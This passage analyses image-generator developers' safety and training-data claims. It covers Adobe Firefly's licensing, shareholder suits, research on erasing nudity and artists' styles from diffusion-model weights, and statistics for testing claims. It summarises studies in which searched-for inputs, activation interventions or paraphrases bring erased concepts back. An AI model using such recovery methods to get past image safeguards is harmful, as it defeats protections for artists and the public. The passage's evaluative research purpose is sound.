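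Adobe promises to avoid infringement, but copyright doesn't protect style, so Firefly could imitate a living painter's style without breaking that promise. Adobe does not say that Firefly can't imitate a living artist whose work Adobe never licensed, though many people will take its statements that way.

The claim also covers only Adobe's own models. Adobe says it may offer other companies' models in its apps, and those models are trained on different data.

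### How Adobe defines "commercially safe"

On its current Firefly page, Adobe says it developed the product "to prevent it from creating content that infringes copyright" and describes it as "designed to be commercially safe". In a shorter marketing text, *Commercially safe creative AI*, Adobe omits "designed to be" and invites customers to feel confident "knowing they're safe for commercial use".

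Adobe's *Firefly Legal FAQs* (2024), a document for business customers, defines "designed to be commercially safe" to mean that Adobe is taking "a thoughtful approach" to developing and implementing the models, "in a manner that is designed to reduce the risk" of problems such as copyright or brand infringement. Adobe gives the licensed and public-domain training data as an example of this approach.

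The definition is much weaker than the marketing text. It describes Adobe's practices and goals but does not quantify the remaining risk or mention artists' styles.

The same document describes a more concrete promise, an indemnity that some customers can buy. Under this contract, Adobe takes over the legal defence and pays the damages if somebody claims that a Firefly picture infringes their rights. It covers patents, copyright, trademarks, publicity rights and privacy rights, up to the liability cap in the customer's existing contract. It does not cover claims that arise because the customer edited the picture (even in Adobe's own Creative Cloud programs), combined it with other material, or used it in a particular context.

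The indemnity is better evidence of Adobe's confidence than the slogan, because Adobe stands to lose money if it is wrong. But it only shows confidence about lawsuits. Copyright does not protect style, so Adobe could offer the same indemnity on a model that imitated hundreds of living painters well.

### From licensed pictures to absent styles

To conclude from Adobe's training data that Firefly can't imitate living artists without their agreement, one has to accept three premises:

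1. Adobe had permission, or needed none, for every picture it used.
2. None of those pictures shows the style of a living artist who did not agree.
3. A model can't produce a style that is missing from its training pictures.

Adobe claims only that it has permission to use the training data. This is plausible for most of the data, since Adobe runs the marketplace and has a licence agreement with the contributors. The claim still depends on contributors' honesty, because someone who uploads another person's picture cannot give Adobe a valid licence for it.

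Adobe's licences do not ensure that the artists whose styles Firefly can learn have agreed to it. A licence covers a picture, not the style it imitates. Suppose an illustrator paints a harbour in the manner of a famous living painter and sells it through Adobe Stock. The illustrator owns the picture, and Adobe pays for it and trains Firefly on it. Adobe has then kept every promise it made about its data, even though the painter has agreed to nothing.

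Adobe says it overhauled moderation on Adobe Stock and made it easier to report content that breaks the contributor guidelines, particularly content that "replicates other artists' names and styles without their permission". A report can get a picture removed from the marketplace, but it can't remove the picture's influence from a model that Adobe has already trained on it.

For artists who sell their own work through Adobe Stock, licensing makes it more likely that Firefly learns their style. Adobe has their permission to train on the pictures and pays them, but the model may then be trained on hundreds of works by one person and learn to make more like them.

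A model trained on public-domain art learns the styles of dead artists directly, and its developer needs nobody's permission. The model can also learn part of a living artist's style from the work of earlier artists whom that artist learned from.

The premise about missing styles fails, as in the Spiderman example, because a model might learn the palette from one group of pictures and the brushwork from another. It is hard to predict without testing how closely the combination would resemble a particular artist's work.

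With Firefly Custom Models, Adobe further trains a version of Firefly on pictures a customer supplies, for that customer's use only. If those pictures were in a living artist's style, the custom version would probably learn that style, regardless of what was in Adobe's own data. Adobe's indemnity doesn't cover claims arising from pictures supplied for custom training.

Licensed data probably makes imitation less likely. A training set collected from across the web may include most of a well-known painter's work, with captions that name the painter. Firefly's training data would include that painter's style mainly through the work of imitators, if at all, and may include almost nothing like the work of an obscure painter with no imitators. The difference is real for many artists, but it varies from one to the next, and Adobe does not publish tests that would show which artists it applies to.

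### What the ban on artists' names can keep out

Adobe Stock bans artists' names from the titles and keywords of both ordinary photographs and illustrations and AI-generated pictures. For AI-generated pictures, the ban also applies to the prompt. Adobe gives Banksy, Yayoi Kusama and Frank Gehry as examples, and also bars the names of films, comics and other creative works.

If Adobe enforces the rule on titles and keywords, and trains Firefly on those words, the model has fewer chances to learn to connect a name with a style. Typing "Kusama" should then have little effect on the picture, even if Firefly's prompt filter doesn't remove the name.

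But the rule can leave images in an artist's style in the training data under other keywords. Kusama is known for pumpkins covered in rows of dots. A contributor can upload a picture of such a pumpkin with the keywords "pumpkin" and "polka dots", and the model can learn to draw it. A Firefly user who asks for a yellow pumpkin with rows of black dots may then get something close to her work without naming her.

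The rule on prompts is harder to enforce. Adobe can read a title, but it normally can't see a prompt that a contributor types into another company's product, such as Midjourney. The contributor can also describe the style without naming anyone, or use Midjourney's style reference feature, which works from a picture. Adobe's policy does not mention reference pictures.

Adobe makes an exception for photographs, illustrations and vector drawings that contributors submit as "illustrative editorial" content. These may name an artist where the name is relevant in context, as it presumably would be for a photograph of a Banksy mural. The exception doesn't cover AI-generated pictures. Adobe doesn't say in the policy whether Firefly trains on editorial content.

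### Midjourney pictures in Firefly's training data

Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (April 2024) reported that Adobe trained Firefly partly on images from competing generators such as Midjourney. According to the article, Adobe had presented Firefly as a "commercially safe" alternative to these competitors and had never made clear in numerous presentations and public posts that it used their images for training.

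About 5% of the pictures used to train Adobe's image generator were AI-generated, including some from Midjourney, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*, which summarised Bloomberg's findings. Bloomberg relied on statements in Adobe's Discord group. Contributors had sold the AI-generated pictures on Adobe Stock, and Adobe trained on them along with the other pictures.

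An Adobe spokesperson told Bloomberg that every picture on Adobe Stock, AI-generated or not, goes through rigorous moderation to make sure it contains no copyrighted content, trademarks, characters, logos or artists' names. That list does not include style, so a Midjourney picture in a living painter's style, with no name attached, would have passed these checks.

An artist's style could therefore have reached Firefly indirectly. Midjourney's model was trained on pictures collected across the internet, and a user could have asked it for a picture in a living painter's style, then sold the result through Adobe Stock. Adobe would then have had a licence for a picture whose style came from works it had never licensed. Nobody has published a count of such pictures, and many of the AI-generated pictures were probably ordinary stock subjects that imitated no particular artist.

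It is also less clear that Adobe had all the permission it needed. The Decoder points out that Midjourney's terms prohibit using its pictures to train AI models. Adobe got its Midjourney pictures from contributors, so those terms may not have applied to it. Adobe has a similar rule for Firefly and tells business customers they may not train their own models on its pictures.

Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor who works on copyright and advertising law, thought the AI-generated pictures probably did not make Firefly less commercially safe. She said Adobe did not have to disclose its training data as long as it wasn't misleading consumers. But she thought the practice undermined the idea that Firefly is unique, according to a Bloomberg passage in the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images*.

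Her views are compatible, because a customer's legal risk depends mostly on what is in the finished picture, which the AI-generated training pictures may not have changed much. Adobe's case for choosing Firefly over Midjourney depended on where Firefly's training pictures came from, and some came from Midjourney.

### The training summary for Firefly Image Model 5

Adobe has since published more about its data in its November 2025 public summary for Firefly Image Model 5. The summary covers photographs, illustrations, vector drawings and video. The table compares Adobe's entries with its general public statements about Firefly.

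| Adobe's public claim | Entry in the summary | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| It uses licensed content, such as Adobe Stock. | "Yes" to having commercial licences for images and video. | Consistent, but Adobe does not name Adobe Stock or give its share of the data. |
| It pays Adobe Stock contributors. | It also used OpenImages v7, a large public dataset, and other datasets with permissive licences. | No conflict, but Adobe doesn't say that it paid the people who made these pictures. |
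| It uses public-domain content whose copyright has expired. | It used public-domain pictures and pictures under CC0, a licence that gives up copyright. | The claim is too narrow. A CC0 picture can be new, and its maker can be alive. |
| It trains only on content for which it has permission or rights. | "Yes" to having other private datasets from third parties. | Readers can't check this, because Adobe names none of the datasets. |
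| It does not mine the web. | It used no crawlers, but took pictures from selected websites, including Flickr. | Depends on what "mine" means. |
| It does not train on customers' content. | "No" to both questions about user data. | Consistent. |
| It does not mention AI-generated pictures. | It used pictures from Firefly Image Model 5 and an internal Adobe model. | The claim omits a source. |

The unnamed private datasets are the largest gap. The entry covers data that Adobe did not license commercially from the rightsholders or their representatives, such as data from private databases or intermediaries. An intermediary may still have been able to give Adobe permission. But Adobe doesn't name the suppliers, describe the pictures or say how many there are, so artists can't find out whether their work was included.

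Adobe has a reasonable defence of its use of Flickr. It says it "did not crawl online sources" but searched for limited amounts of CC0 and public-domain content on photo-hosting, educational and museum websites that allowed downloads. It did this between March 2023 and May 2024. This is very different from copying whatever a crawler finds. Still, a customer who reads that Adobe does not train on "content mined from the web" would probably not expect Flickr to be a source. People who upload pictures to photo-hosting sites also choose the licence themselves, and may choose one they have no right to grant.

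Adobe had already disclosed its use of openly licensed data. In written answers to the U.S. Senate, Rao (2023), then Adobe's general counsel, listed "openly licensed content" among the sources for the first version of Firefly. GZERO Media's *Adobe’s Firefly is impressive and promises it’s copyright safe* quotes the same phrase from Adobe's website. Adobe's later description mentions only licensed and public-domain content. This is accurate, since openly licensed content is licensed, but readers will probably take "licensed" to mean pictures that Adobe paid for.

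The summary would not reveal AI-generated pictures from contributors. The form's question about synthetic data covers only pictures "created by the provider or on their behalf". Adobe has not created a picture that a contributor makes with Midjourney and sells through Adobe Stock, so the picture would count as commercially licensed content, for which the form requires only a "yes" and the type of media.

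Adobe's entries would therefore look the same whether contributors' AI-generated pictures made up none of the data or 5% of it. In a collection of more than a billion, 5% would be at least 50 million pictures. Bloomberg reported the 5% figure for an earlier Firefly model, and the share in Image Model 5 could be higher or lower.

Firefly could also pick up a style from Adobe's own synthetic pictures if the internal model that made them had learned it. Adobe does not describe that model's training data in the summary. Adobe also lists Firefly Image Model 5 as a source of its own training pictures, which presumably means an earlier version made them.

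### Shareholder lawsuits over Adobe's statements

In 2026, shareholders filed two derivative lawsuits in a California federal court concerning Adobe's statements about its training data. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues a company's directors and officers on the company's behalf.

A pension fund filed the first on 24 April. SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) quotes Adobe's claims that it developed Firefly to prevent infringement and does not mine the web to train it. The fund calls these claims inaccurate because Adobe trained SlimLM, a small language model that helps people with documents on their phones, on the text dataset SlimPajama. According to the fund, SlimPajama derives from another dataset that contained Books3, a collection of about 196,640 pirated books.

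The argument is weak against Firefly because Adobe's claims are about Firefly's training data, and pirated books in a different model's training data don't make them false. The fund tries to connect the two models by alleging that Adobe developed SlimLM "as part of its AI offerings via Firefly". The research paper the fund quotes describes SlimLM as a model for summarising documents and answering questions about them, and mentions a research demo. In a separate suit over the use of books, *Tanzer v. Adobe Inc. Complaint* (2026) links SlimLM to Adobe programs such as Acrobat, which is for documents.

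At least one of the fund's other allegations is wrong. The fund says Adobe's chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, stepped down on 12 March. He was still in the job in September, when Constellation Research's *Adobe reports solid Q3, tops 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) called him the outgoing chief executive and named Anil Chakravarthy, another defendant, as his successor from 1 December.

The second suit, *Hirschberger v. Narayen*, followed on 16 June. The shareholder accuses Adobe's executives of misleading investors by saying that the company trained its AI models on licensed and public-domain content, according to Daily Journal's *Adobe hit with derivative suit over AI training claims* (2026). This suit challenges Adobe's claim about its data more directly, but Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Adobe directors, officers sued again by shareholders* (2026) reports that it also relies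 on SlimPajama, a text dataset. The outcome may depend on whether Adobe made its statements about Firefly alone or let investors think they applied to all of its models.

Both suits face obstacles unrelated to training data. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability, expected Adobe's executives to seek dismissal of the pension fund's suit with the usual defences. Shareholders normally have to ask the board to act before they sue, and courts tend to defer to good-faith business decisions. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, suggested that such early suits may be "feelers" to see how courts respond, according to ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI*.

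By 21 August 2026, the suits were still at the stage of deciding which judge would hear them:

- The shareholders had asked Judge Breyer to combine their two cases, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Plaintiffs in SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust & Hirschberger seek to consolidate* (2026) reported.
- Adobe had asked another judge, Scott Corley, to treat them as related to *Lyon* and *Kleiner*, two copyright suits by book authors that were already before her. If she agreed, she would take over the shareholders' cases as well.
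- Judge Scott Corley had just dismissed the *Tanzer* suit because the complaint did not sufficiently allege an injury, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Adobe seeks to relate recently filed securities derivative suits* (2026).

Authors suing the chip company Nvidia made more allegations about books in an amended complaint filed on 24 November. They alleged that Nvidia had shared 250 million pages with Adobe, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent*. If they are right, Adobe received a great deal of pirated text, but this would not show that it trained Firefly on unlicensed pictures.

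## Removing a concept from the model's weights

Data filtering and licensing take effect before training. If a finished model draws something unwanted, its developer can train a new one on different data, which is expensive, or change the existing model's weights.

In the strict sense, removing a concept from a model's weights means that no input can make the model produce it. If nudity were removed this way, no prompt or uploaded picture could produce a nude, even with every filter switched off. Researchers also use "erased" in a weaker sense, for a concept the model no longer produces in response to ordinary prompts.

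In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish destroying a model's knowledge of a concept from steering the model away from it. If someone asks an edited model for a dog and gets a picture without one, either could have happened. Image generators draw something coherent even for a string of random letters, so an unrelated picture doesn't prove that the model has lost its knowledge of dogs.

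In the documents described so far, none of the five companies claims to have removed artists' styles or explicit content from a model's weights, in either sense. Researchers have tried to do this with open-weight models, and their results show how strong such a claim would be.

### How one erasure method works

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced ESD, a method that later studies often use for comparison, and applied it to Stable Diffusion, an open-weight diffusion model. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps, predicting at each step which part of the current picture is noise. It can make this prediction with or without a prompt, and the difference between the two predictions reflects what the prompt adds.

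ESD trains the model to do the opposite of what the prompt asks:

1. Make two copies of the model. Freeze the weights of one and leave the other free to change.
2. Give the changeable copy the concept as a prompt, such as "nudity" or an artist's name, and stop it partway through a picture.
3. Have the frozen copy predict the noise in that unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt and once without.
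4. Calculate a target from the two predictions.
5. Adjust the changeable copy so that its own prediction for the prompt moves closer to the target.
6. Repeat this 1,000 times.

The target is

*target = a − η × (b − a)*

where *a* is the frozen copy's prediction without the prompt, *b* is its prediction with the prompt, and *η* sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that at one point in the picture *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.8, so the prompt raises the prediction by 0.3. With a strength of 1, the target is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. After training, the prompt lowers the prediction by about as much as it used to raise it, which steers the picture away from the concept.

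The method needs no pictures of the concept, because the frozen copy can already generate them. It also takes little compute, whereas retraining Stable Diffusion on filtered data for version 2.0 took 150,000 hours of processor time.

### What ESD did to nudity and artists' styles

Gandikota and colleagues tested the erasure of nudity with 4,703 prompts, many of which mentioned nothing sexual. An automatic detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from the unedited model and 134 from the edited one, a drop of 83%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developer had filtered explicit pictures out of its training data, still produced 417. It was trained separately from the unedited model, so filtering may not explain the whole difference between them.

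A stronger edit removed more nudity but did more damage to pictures of ordinary objects. At a strength of 1, a classifier's accuracy on those pictures fell by 7%. At a strength of 10, the edit removed 92% of the nudity, but accuracy fell by 34%. Some prompts still produced nudity at that strength, so the edit did not completely remove the concept.

Gandikota and colleagues erased the styles of four modern artists, including Kelly McKernan and Thomas Kinkade, and one Japanese series from the model. They asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture came from the same artist as five real works. The artists' own works averaged 3.85. The unedited model's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for real works by similar artists. After erasure, the model's imitations averaged 1.12.

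The removal looks almost complete for prompts that name the artist, which were the ones used for these pictures. The edit also changed only the layers through which a prompt's words influence the picture, so the study doesn't show whether the model could still produce the style from a description.

The researchers chose those layers because changing the other layers to erase van Gogh also removed aspects of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. They wanted this wider effect for nudity, so they changed the other layers to erase it. An edit limited to the prompt layers works roughly like a blocklist for one name, except that it is part of the weights and stays with every copy of the model.

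### How often erased concepts come back

In 2023, Rohit Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method for removing concepts from a model's weights "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Gandikota and one of those colleagues, David Bau, later worked with Lu on tests that contradict this claim.

Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used classifiers to check how often each concept still appeared, first with ordinary prompts and then with inputs they had searched for to try to bring it back. The table gives the higher result from two such searches, along with the classifiers' accuracy on unrelated concepts, which should stay high.

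| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, searched-for inputs | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD, prompt layers | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |

All seven methods seem to work with ordinary prompts. The version of ESD meant for artists' styles let the concept through in only 3.6% of those cases, but in 65.9% of cases with inputs found by search. The methods that resisted the searches best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. A method that resisted one kind of test could still fail another. With STEREO, the erased concept reappeared in 21.2% of cases in a different test.

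These averages are mostly over objects and don't include nudity. An erased concept sometimes returns without an elaborate search, too. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports that prompts with a related meaning but different words can bring it back.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, audited six erasure methods, examining nudity and styles separately. They used information from the original model to alter the edited model's internal activity while it generated images. They could test five of the methods on nudity, which reappeared in 48% to 77% of the test pictures, depending on the method, compared with at most 6% after random alterations of the same size.

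The results for painters varied widely:

| Painter | Unedited model | Edited models, after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | 47% | 0% with all six methods |
| Van Gogh | 68% | 0% to 15% with three methods |
| Kirchner | 89% | 0% to 15% with five methods |
| Seurat | 84% | 55% to 94% with five methods |

Seurat painted in small dots, a style that may be easier to recover than a less distinctive one. Shi and colleagues found that some recovered pictures had only the textures or parts associated with a concept, though they don't use this to explain Seurat in particular.

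The high figures don't prove that the edited models still contained nudity or Seurat's style, because the intervention supplied information about the concept. The researchers also ran each audit in two ways and reported the stronger outcome, which makes recovery look somewhat easier. The zeros for Monet don't prove that his style was gone either, because an intervention that the researchers didn't try might have recovered it.

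Users of a closed generator can't alter its internal activity, and without the weights it is much harder to search for inputs that bring back an erased concept. Imperfect erasure could therefore still help OpenAI or Midjourney block cases that their filters miss, but it would not justify telling the public that the model can't draw nudes.

### What erasure does to similar artists

Styles overlap, so it is hard to erase one painter without affecting others. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, measured this for five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion. After erasing an artist, they prompted the model for that artist, for paraphrases or closely related terms, and for similar artists they had not erased (for van Gogh, these included Cézanne and Bernard). The figures show how often CLIP recognised what the prompt asked for, averaged over 15 artists.

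| Model | Erased artist (lower is better) | Paraphrases (lower is better) | Similar artists (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 72.3% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 21.1% | 52.2% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 20.2% | 36.7% | 49.2% |
| ESD | 15.1% | 61.9% | 40.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5% | 37.4% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.7% | 45.3% | 22.8% |

Methods that suppressed the erased artist's style more completely also did more damage to the styles of similar artists. Receler suppressed the erased artist best, but accuracy on similar artists fell from 69.0% to 22.8%. In one example, erasing Hieronymus Bosch left models poor at imitating Albrecht Altdorfer. A company that erased every living painter who asked would also make its product worse at imitating painters who hadn't asked, including dead ones whose work anyone may use.

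After ESD, the model also still produced a match for 61.9% of paraphrases. CLIP measures style imperfectly, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

Newer methods reportedly have smaller side effects. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that a method called CeFlune reached an average erasure rate of 96.83% on Stable Diffusion 3. Its average CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell only from 25.37 to 24.83. ConceptPrune erased slightly more, at 97.75%, but its CLIP score fell to 15.16.

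Considerable damage to a model can lower its CLIP score only slightly, though. In Lu and colleagues' tests on unrelated concepts, STEREO scored 29.0 and UCE scored 31.2, but the classifiers recognised the intended concept in 52.8% of STEREO's pictures and 75.0% of UCE's.

### None of the five developers claims removal

Each company describes safeguards that might suggest a change to the model, but none claims that such a change removed an ability.

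| Company | Closest statement | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It used "model level interventions" against racy content in DALL·E 3. | Its only example is changes to the training data. |
| Adobe | Firefly has safeguards before training, during generation, on prompts and on output. | The list doesn't include changing a trained model to remove a concept. |
| Google | Its image model cards list training methods among the safety measures. | Google doesn't claim that the training removed the ability to draw anything. |
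| Microsoft | It filters training data and adds classifiers to the system. | It assumes that image generators can still produce harmful content. |
| Midjourney | It "prevents users from creating certain images". | It describes moderation and doesn't mention changing the weights. |

The cards for Images 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1 are newer than these statements and could differ.

A company's research is also separate from its claims about products. Amara and colleagues include staff from Google Research and Google DeepMind, but they tested Stable Diffusion, which is not a Google model. They concluded that many of the erasure techniques available in early 2025 were "not yet ready for real-world deployment". This is no evidence that Google used any of them in its own generators. A patent on an erasure method would not prove use either, since a company can patent a method without using it.

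A developer might have tried erasure without announcing it. If OpenAI did so with Images 2.0, the policy-violating pictures in its own test show that the erasure was incomplete.

Closed developers also have less reason to erase concepts. Gandikota and colleagues wanted a safeguard for models that anyone can download, because users of the first Stable Diffusion could easily disable its nudity filter. Users of ChatGPT or Firefly can't switch off a filter that runs on the company's computers. The company can also adjust that filter at any time without risking the quality of unrelated pictures. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that making a model forget is harder than teaching it more.

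### Steering DALL·E 3 away from racy pictures

OpenAI's measure against unrequested racy pictures in DALL·E 3 resembles ESD in some ways. It is a version of classifier guidance, in which a classifier influences a diffusion model's picture as the model generates it. At each step, the classifier's response to the unfinished picture indicates which changes would make it less racy, and the system shifts the picture in that direction.

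DALL·E 3 used this method only for a second attempt, after the output classifier had flagged the first. OpenAI wrote that the method could "nudge" borderline cases towards more appropriate pictures.

ESD and classifier guidance both steer an image away from a concept during generation. ESD trains this steering into the model's weights, while classifier guidance applies it from outside and leaves the weights unchanged. OpenAI could therefore adjust how strongly or how often the steering acted without retraining the model, and it planned to experiment with the thresholds to preserve image quality. The steering began only after the model had made a racy image, so the measure relied on an ability that strict removal would have eliminated.

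### Training the assistant to refuse

Developers also train chat assistants to refuse certain requests. In DALL·E 3, this training changed ChatGPT's weights. The image generator is a separate model, so the training could not remove anything from it.

GPT-4o has no separate image generator, but OpenAI says that post-training (training after the main training run) lets the chat model refuse before it starts generating an image.

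OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generation with its filters alone, and then with the filters and the chat model's refusals together. For erotic content, it reported these results:

| Test | Measure | Filters only | Filters and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 364 examples from human testers | No output that broke the policy | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| | Acceptable requests not refused | 91.2% | 88.4% |
| 927 automatically generated examples | No output that broke the policy | 99.0% | 99.2% |
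| | Acceptable requests not refused | 87.5% | 85.9% |

The refusals made the system slightly safer but also led it to reject acceptable requests more often. Some output still broke the policy with every safeguard active. An automatic grader judged the results and may have made mistakes, but if it was broadly right, GPT-4o could still draw the erotic content that OpenAI was trying to block.

OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. This too makes forbidden images rarer, but the model can still generate them.

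### Training the image model to avoid a subject

A developer could also train the image model itself to avoid nudity, for example by rewarding it for drawing clothed figures when a prompt asks for naked ones. This would change the image model's weights, and the developer could truthfully say it had made the model safer, but the model might have learned only which prompts to avoid. UCE and ESD also change a model's weights, and Lu and colleagues could often restore the removed concept afterwards.

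OpenAI adjusts GPT-4o's image generation through post-training, which it says is meant to reduce bias. It planned to add more diverse examples so that requests such as "a picture of a doctor" would produce a wider range of people. It doesn't describe using post-training to stop the image generator from producing nudity or imitating artists' styles. Google's list of training methods is too general to show whether any of them targeted explicit pictures.

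Developers couldn't apply ESD to GPT-4o without adapting it. OpenAI describes DALL·E as a diffusion model and GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, which means it predicts each piece of a picture from the pieces before it. ESD changes a diffusion model's noise predictions, so an equivalent method for GPT-4o would need a different training target. The recovery rates above also come from diffusion models, mostly Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 2022, and erased concepts might be easier or harder to recover in a newer autoregressive generator.

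## Which claims an outsider can refute or confirm

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. For example, one nude from a model would disprove its developer's claim that "Our model cannot make nudes", but "We take safety seriously" is not falsifiable, because a company could say it whatever its model produced. The table lists, in simplified wording, the main kinds of claim about image generators.

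| Claim | What would refute it | What would support it | Who could observe this |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot make X." | One clear picture of X from that model | Failed attempts to produce X with every filter off | Any user might refute it. Strong support requires access to the model without its filters. |
| "The system is designed to decline X." | Proof that the company built no such measure | Frequent refusals, or internal documents | Users see refusals. Insiders, courts and regulators can see the design. |
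| "Our checks block 99% of X." | A clearly lower rate on the same test | A similar rate on the same test | Anyone with the prompts, the grading rule and the tested version |
| "We filtered the data." | Records showing that no filter ran | Counts of X before and after filtering | Insiders, courts, regulators and auditors |
| "We did not train on Y." | Y in the training data, or a near-exact copy of it from the model | A search of the complete data | Anyone might find a copy. A search requires the data. |
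| "Users may not make X." | Current terms without the rule | Current terms with the rule | Anyone |

### Claims about what the model or system does

One picture of blocked content refutes a claim that a generator "cannot" produce it, because the claim covers every possible prompt. The tester still has to establish which model made the picture, since a product such as Bing Image Creator offers several. If the tester uploads a nude and the model changes only the background, the result refutes a claim that no input can produce a nude, but not a claim limited to text prompts.

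No number of refusals proves that a model cannot make something, because a capable model behind a good filter can look the same to a user as a model without the ability.

OpenAI says DALL·E 3 "is designed to decline" requests for images in the style of a living artist. One such image from DALL·E 3 would not refute this, because a system can fail to do what it was designed to do. It would refute the eSafety Commissioner's version, that DALL·E 3 "refuses" these requests, if that means it always does.

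If DALL·E 3 had accepted 95 of 100 requests that named living artists, readers could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's block on such requests was broken or no longer in place. But showing that OpenAI never built the block would require internal records or an employee's account.

### Claims about the training data

An explicit image from a generator does not refute the developer's claim that it filtered the training data, because filters miss some images and a model can produce explicit content by combining what it learned from harmless ones.

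Vague wording can make a claim hard to refute even for someone who has the company's records. OpenAI describes its filtering as "rigorous" in *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, but gives no error rate to show what that means. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), published under a California law on training data, mentions "safety filtering to remove certain data". The filtering covers data with a known risk of containing child sexual abuse material and "other categories of sensitive or disallowed content". Midjourney forbids users to make adult nudity, so "disallowed" may include nudes, but the company doesn't say so. The statement would be true even if Midjourney had removed only a few risky collections and kept all the nudes in the rest of its data.

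Outsiders have a better chance of refuting a claim that something was never in the data, because models sometimes reproduce training pictures. Adobe says it doesn't train Firefly on customers' content. If Firefly returned a near-exact copy of a photograph that existed only in a customer's private files, that would be strong evidence against this claim. Finding no copies would prove little, since a model can learn from pictures without reproducing them.

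### What 100 clean results show

Suppose someone wants to find out whether a company has removed nudity from a model or only put a filter around it, and the two seem equally likely before the test. The filter would let through 0.5% of the test prompts, close to the 0.52% that OpenAI measured on sexual prompts for Images 2.5 Sunburst, while true removal would let through none.

The tester sends 100 prompts and gets no nudes. Removal was certain to give this result, but the filter had a good chance of giving it as well:

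*0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.606*

Bayes' rule combines these chances with the even odds at the start:

*P(removal | 100 clean results) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.606) = 0.62*

The 100 clean results raise the probability of removal from 50% to only about 62%. If the next prompt produces a nude, the probability falls to zero.

The answer depends heavily on how good the filter is. The table gives the probability of removal given a run of clean results, again starting from even odds.

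| Clean results in a row | Filter lets through 5% | Filter lets through 0.5% | Filter lets through 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 62% | 51% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 56% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% | 62% |

The better a company's filter is, the harder it is for outsiders to tell it from removal. A 50% starting estimate that the content was removed is generous when no developer has claimed removal. A tester who starts at 10% would reach only about 15% after 100 clean results, if the alternative is a filter that misses 0.5% of the time.

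The calculation also makes some assumptions that a real test may not meet:

- **The prompts are independent.** A hundred versions of "a nude on a beach" may all pass or all fail together. In the extreme case they count as one prompt, and the probability of removal rises from 50% to 50.1%.
- **The system stays the same.** An update halfway through would mix results from two systems.
- **The tester recognises every nude.** This is easier for nudity than for an artist's style.
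- **There are only two explanations.** An incomplete change to the weights might also let through 0.5%, and these results could not distinguish it from the filter.

### The rule of three

A tester can also estimate how often a system fails without assuming anything about the cause. If *p* is the true failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The highest rate that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfies

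*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small rates

*p ≈ 3 / n*

Under the statistical rule of three, if 100 prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.5% requires 600 prompts without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million requires 3 million. If the tester's grader recognises only 80% of failures, the bound after 100 prompts rises to about 3.8%.

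The bound never reaches zero, so it can support a claim that something rarely happens, but not that it cannot happen. It also applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. If ordinary portrait requests produce no nudes, that provides little evidence about what happens when people try to get one.

### Repeating a developer's test

Suppose a developer says that its system lets through 0.5% of sexual prompts. An outsider tries 500 prompts and gets 10 explicit pictures, where the stated rate would produce two or three on average. If the rate were really 0.5% for those prompts, 10 or more explicit pictures would appear in fewer than one in 3,000 such tests.

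The developer could still reply, perhaps correctly, that the outsider wrote harder prompts, graded the pictures more strictly or tested another version. OpenAI's own figure for Images 2.0 differed between its April and September cards, and OpenAI didn't explain why.

To check a developer's stated blocking rate, an outsider needs the developer's prompts, its grading rule and a version of the generator that doesn't change. An outsider with only some of these can run a different test. The results may be more useful to the public, but they don't show whether the developer reported its own test correctly.

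### What an error code reveals

A documented error code can identify which part of a system stopped a request. Responses from Google's image APIs vary greatly in how useful they are as evidence about the model.

| Response | What acted | What the tester learns about the model |
|---|---|---|
| A text reply that declines the request | The model | It refused this request. It may still be able to draw the picture. |
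| A code for a blocked prompt | The prompt filter | Nothing, because the filter stopped the request. |
| A code for a blocked sexual picture | The picture filter | It made a picture that the filter classed as sexual. |
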